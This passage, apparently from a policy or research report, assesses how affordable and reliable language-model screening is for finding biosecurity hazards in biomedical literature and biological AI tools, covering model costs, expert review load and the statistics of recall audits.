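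No study appears to have tested an appeal process for hazard flags. One could help because experts will sometimes be wrong and authors know details that an abstract omits. Restricted access makes the screen hard for outsiders to check.

The sample size needs particular care. In the review described in *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*, Claude proposed excluding 663 of 687 records. The team checked a random 66 of those 663 and agreed with every exclusion. That result is still consistent with as many as 28 missed studies, more than the 24 records Claude had proposed keeping.

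Suppose a hazard team receives 1,000 items a week, one of them hazardous, and both models have the recall and specificity used in the worked example. Together, the models would flag about 22 to 42 items, depending on how much their errors overlap. With 10 refusals and a sample of 40 set-aside items, experts would read 72 to 92 items a week, which would take 12 to 15 hours at ten minutes each. Known hazards and second readings would add a little more.

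After a year, the team would have sampled about 2,080 of the roughly 49,000 items set aside. Even if none of the sampled items were hazardous, up to 70 hazards could remain among those set aside, compared with about 50 that the screen had found. A year of sampling could therefore reveal that a screen was very poor, but it could not confirm that a good one had reached 95% recall.

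## Whether the approach scales

A hazard screen involves three kinds of ongoing work: a model reads the items, experts review the ones it flags, and people audit the ones it excludes. The reading grows with the number of items, the expert review with the number of flags, and the auditing with the rarity of hazards. Models can already read every new biomedical abstract for a modest sum. Experts could keep up with the flags from one preprint server, but probably not with those from the whole field. When hazards are very rare, an audit can take more human time than reviewing the flags.

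### The cost of model reading

The most expensive model in the original *SESR-Eval* test cost $36.70 per review at April 2025 prices. Reviews averaged about 1,440 records, so each record cost under 3 cents. Huotala and colleagues later ran newer models at September 2026 prices.

The table below applies both sets of costs to 34,000 records, about as many as Epoch AI's search for biological tools returned, and to a year of new entries in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. PubMed added 1,567,478 entries in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE PubMed Production Statistics*.

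| Model | Prices from | Cost per record | 34,000 records | A year of PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 0.15 cents | $50 | $2,400 |
| GPT-4o | April 2025 | 0.9 cents | $320 | $15,000 |
| o3-mini | April 2025 | 2.6 cents | $870 | $40,000 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | September 2026 | 0.8 cents | $260 | $12,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | September 2026 | 2.5 cents | $870 | $40,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | September 2026 | 3.8 cents | $1,300 | $60,000 |

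Huotala and colleagues use a figure of 89 seconds per paper for human screeners. At that rate, people would need about 840 hours to screen the 34,000 records and about 39,000 hours to screen a year of PubMed, which is a year of full-time work for more than 20 people.

Newer models haven't made screening cheaper, partly because they write out more reasoning before they answer. In the original test, o3-mini, a reasoning model, produced ten times as much output as GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran at low reasoning effort, so running them at higher effort would cost more than the table shows.

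Even so, a team could probably afford to have a model read more than the abstract. If a full paper is about 10,000 tokens, reading it would add about 5 cents at Claude Opus 4.7's input price, or $78,000 for a year of PubMed papers. Getting access to all those papers would be harder than paying for the model.

### How many flags experts can review

GPT-4.1 flagged 23% of keyword-filtered preprints. At that rate, the bioRxiv screen would produce about 550 flags over two years, or five a week. One expert spending ten minutes on each abstract could read a week's flags in under an hour.

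That estimate is rough because Sharma and colleagues scored the 1,000 most recent preprints instead of a random sample. Research topics change over time, and an outbreak can fill several months with papers on one pathogen, so the true rate for the two years could be higher or lower. The estimate also leaves out anything the keyword filter wrongly removed.

Five flags a week is about 1% of what bioRxiv posted in that period. The next table applies that rate and several others to a year of PubMed.

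| Share of papers flagged | Flags a week | Expert hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 | 5 |
| 0.8% | 241 | 40 |
| 1% | 301 | 50 |
| 2.2% (the earlier worked example) | 663 | 111 |
| 5% | 1,507 | 251 |
| 23% | 6,933 | 1,156 |

Suppose five experts each give one day a week to the work. Together they have 40 hours a week, enough to read 240 flags, so they can keep up with a flag rate of up to about 0.8%. At 1%, the queue would grow by about 60 flags a week, and after a year a new flag would wait about three months. If they needed an hour per flag to read the whole paper, the limit would fall to 0.13%.

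PubMed covers a lot of clinical medicine that a screen should easily exclude, so its flag rate may well be lower than bioRxiv's. But keeping it under 0.8% would still be hard. If 0.1% of papers were hazardous, the screen would need a specificity of about 99.3%, which means a third of otto-SR's false-alarm rate on systematic reviews. A team could reach that specificity by raising the threshold for flagging a paper, but the screen would then miss more hazards.

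### Audits cost more as hazards get rarer

The sample size an audit needs depends on how many misses it has to rule out. The table below applies a screen with otto-SR's recall and specificity to a year of PubMed. It assumes that people spend ten minutes on each flag and one minute on each sampled abstract, and that they find no hazards in the sample.

| Prevalence | Hazardous papers | Hours reviewing flags | Sample needed to show 95% recall | Hours reading the sample |
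|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,675 | 8,000 | 5,700 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 1,567 | 5,700 | 56,000 | 940 |
| 0.01% | 157 | 5,500 | 434,000 | 7,200 |
| 0.001% | 16 | 5,500 | 1,460,000 | 24,300 |

From the first row of the table to the last, the number of hazards falls a thousandfold, the work of reviewing flags falls by about a third, and the audit becomes about 250 times as large. A recall of 95% allows 79 misses among 1,567 hazards, so the audit sample has to be large enough to rule out 80 or more. But the same recall allows no misses among 16 hazards, and people would have to read 95% of the excluded pile to rule out a single one.

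Measuring recall precisely takes even more reading than showing that it exceeds a target. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports that estimating recall to within five percentage points requires a sample of about 385 relevant documents. At a prevalence of 1%, people would have to read about 38,500 documents to find that many, and at 0.1% about 385,000.

A weaker claim takes much less checking to support, but it may be worthless. By the rule of three, if a random sample of about 600 excluded items contains no hazards, we can be 95% confident that less than 0.5% of the excluded pile is hazardous. But if only 0.1% of all papers are hazardous, a screen that flagged nothing would meet that standard too.

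A cleverer audit can't avoid most of this cost. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove a lower limit on how much any valid audit must read. Imagine an excluded pile of N papers with no hazards, and a copy of it in which m papers, chosen at random, are hazardous. Until an auditor opens one of those m papers, the two piles look the same, so the auditor has to treat them the same way. Someone who reads T papers has at most an mT/N chance of opening a hazardous one. It follows that

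average number of papers read ≥ (1 − β − δ) × N / m

where δ is the largest acceptable chance of passing a screen that missed m or more hazards, and β is the largest acceptable chance of failing one that missed none. With both at 5%, an auditor in the 0.1% row would have to read at least 17,000 papers on average, compared with 56,000 for simple random sampling. Choosing papers adaptively could therefore save at most about two-thirds of the work.

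The proof also assumes that the audit labels are correct, so a real audit would need a somewhat larger sample.

### Ways to make audits cheaper

Auditors can do better than random sampling if they trust the model's scores to show where the misses are. *SemReuse* (2026), a method for reusing stored language-model results in databases, divides discarded items into bands by score and checks them from the highest band down until it can certify that it has met the recall target or has checked everything.

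Sampling mostly near the threshold finds borderline misses quickly but gives little assurance about the other excluded papers. Suppose a team samples 10,000 of the 150,000 excluded papers nearest the threshold and 5,000 of the other 1.38 million, and finds no hazards. The borderline group could still contain up to about 45 hazards, and the rest up to about 830. Those 830 would be about ten times as many misses as 95% recall allows in the 0.1% example, and all would be among the papers the model rated least likely to be hazardous.

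Institutions could also pool their audits. If ten funders each screened a tenth of the PubMed stream at a prevalence of 0.1%, each would need a clean sample of about 43,000, for a total of 434,000 across the ten. If they all used the same screen and criteria, a single pooled sample of 56,000 would be enough.

A pooled audit measures only average recall across funders. The 79 misses it allows could all be at one funder, which would have caught only about half of its 157 hazards. Funders would also have to share confidential proposals or agree to sample and label them in the same way.

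Institutions that use different screens can still share labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that one labelled sample can test several screens if everyone finalizes the screens before seeing the labels. To show that less than 1% of each screen's excluded pile is relevant, the labelled items from each pile must all be irrelevant, and each pile needs 299 of them when testing one screen or 528 when testing ten. As with the rule of three, this limits only the share of the excluded pile that is relevant, so recall could still be low.

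A shared test set would let every team check a new model as soon as it came out, without labelling the items again. Building one from random papers would require a lot of screening. *ProxyGuard* (2026) estimates that finding 500 cases may mean screening about 25,000 records at a prevalence of 2%, and about 500,000 at 0.1%. A test set for hazard would therefore consist mostly of hazards that people already knew about, which may be easier for a model to recognise.

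Such a set would need restricted access. Epoch AI already does this in a modest way, removing the information about safeguards from its published database and letting researchers with a legitimate interest request it. But fewer people could then find errors in the labels, and testing a hosted model would still mean sending the items to its provider.

### Whether better models would solve the problem

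Better models would help most with expert review. Nearly all flags are false when hazards are rare, so halving the false-alarm rate would almost halve the experts' work.

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models will achieve this. On software-engineering reviews, where many criteria are conceptual, accuracy barely changed in 18 months. Huotala and colleagues ran two newer models on the full dataset. Both cost about five times as much as GPT-4.1 mini and were no better at separating relevant from irrelevant papers. The researchers suspect that performance may be approaching a ceiling while cost and response time keep rising.

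On clinical questions, by contrast, otto-SR reached high recall and specificity with GPT-4.1, one of the models that did poorly on the software reviews. A study by Józwiak and colleagues, summarised by Huotala and colleagues, also suggests that a suitable prompt can matter more than an expensive model. It used 100 papers on the value of health technologies, chosen because models had disagreed on them most. Gemini 3 Flash performed best, with 91% accuracy, at a twenty-fifth of GPT-5.2's cost per abstract.

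Some hazard criteria are factual, such as whether a paper involves a particular kind of agent, which is much like asking whether a trial enrolled people with depression. Others, such as whether a paper's results would help someone cause serious harm, are closer to the conceptual questions on which models have stopped improving. Models will therefore probably improve faster at excluding obviously harmless papers than at judging borderline ones. Models released since these tests may do better, but nobody seems to have published comparable results for them.

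Even if a screen has missed nothing, the auditor doesn't know that in advance and still has to read a minimum number of excluded items, so the audit would not be cheap. A team could have a second model read everything the screen excluded for perhaps $60,000, which would be a good way to recover some misses. But people would still have to check a random sample for hazards that both models had missed.

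### Triage before and after release

For biological AI tools, timing is a bigger problem than volume. An expert who spent an hour on each of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database would finish in about 30 weeks. But Epoch AI found these models through papers and usually treats the publication date as the release date. Screening that finds tools the same way will rarely happen before other people can use them.

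About 275 of the models have openly released weights, which a developer can't recall once people have downloaded them. A flag raised after release can still alert governments, help defenders decide what to prepare for, and give the developer a reason to restrict the next version. Such a flag is more useful for the 3.8% of models available only through the developer's own interface.

Few developers seem to check for hazards before release, when checking would help most. Only 2.5% of the models, or about 30, have a documented pre-release risk assessment. Of those, 60% are general-purpose language models and the other 12 or so are specialised biological tools. Funders could ask for triage when they award a grant, and developers could do it before they upload a model's weights.

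Papers are also hard to withdraw once people have copied them, but preprint servers could screen them before posting. bioRxiv received about 500 of the preprints in the study each week, and the model would flag about five of them. Running the model would add little delay, because even the slowest one that Huotala and colleagues tested took less than four minutes for 95% of papers, and a server can process many at once. If an expert checked the flags every working day, about 99% of preprints would appear without noticeable delay and the rest would usually wait a day or two.

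That arrangement would work only while the expert kept up. A three-month queue like the one in the PubMed example would either hold up harmless papers for three months or let hazardous ones be published before anyone had read them. Audits are less urgent, because their main purpose is to improve the screen. By the time an auditor finds a missed hazard, the paper or tool will usually be public.
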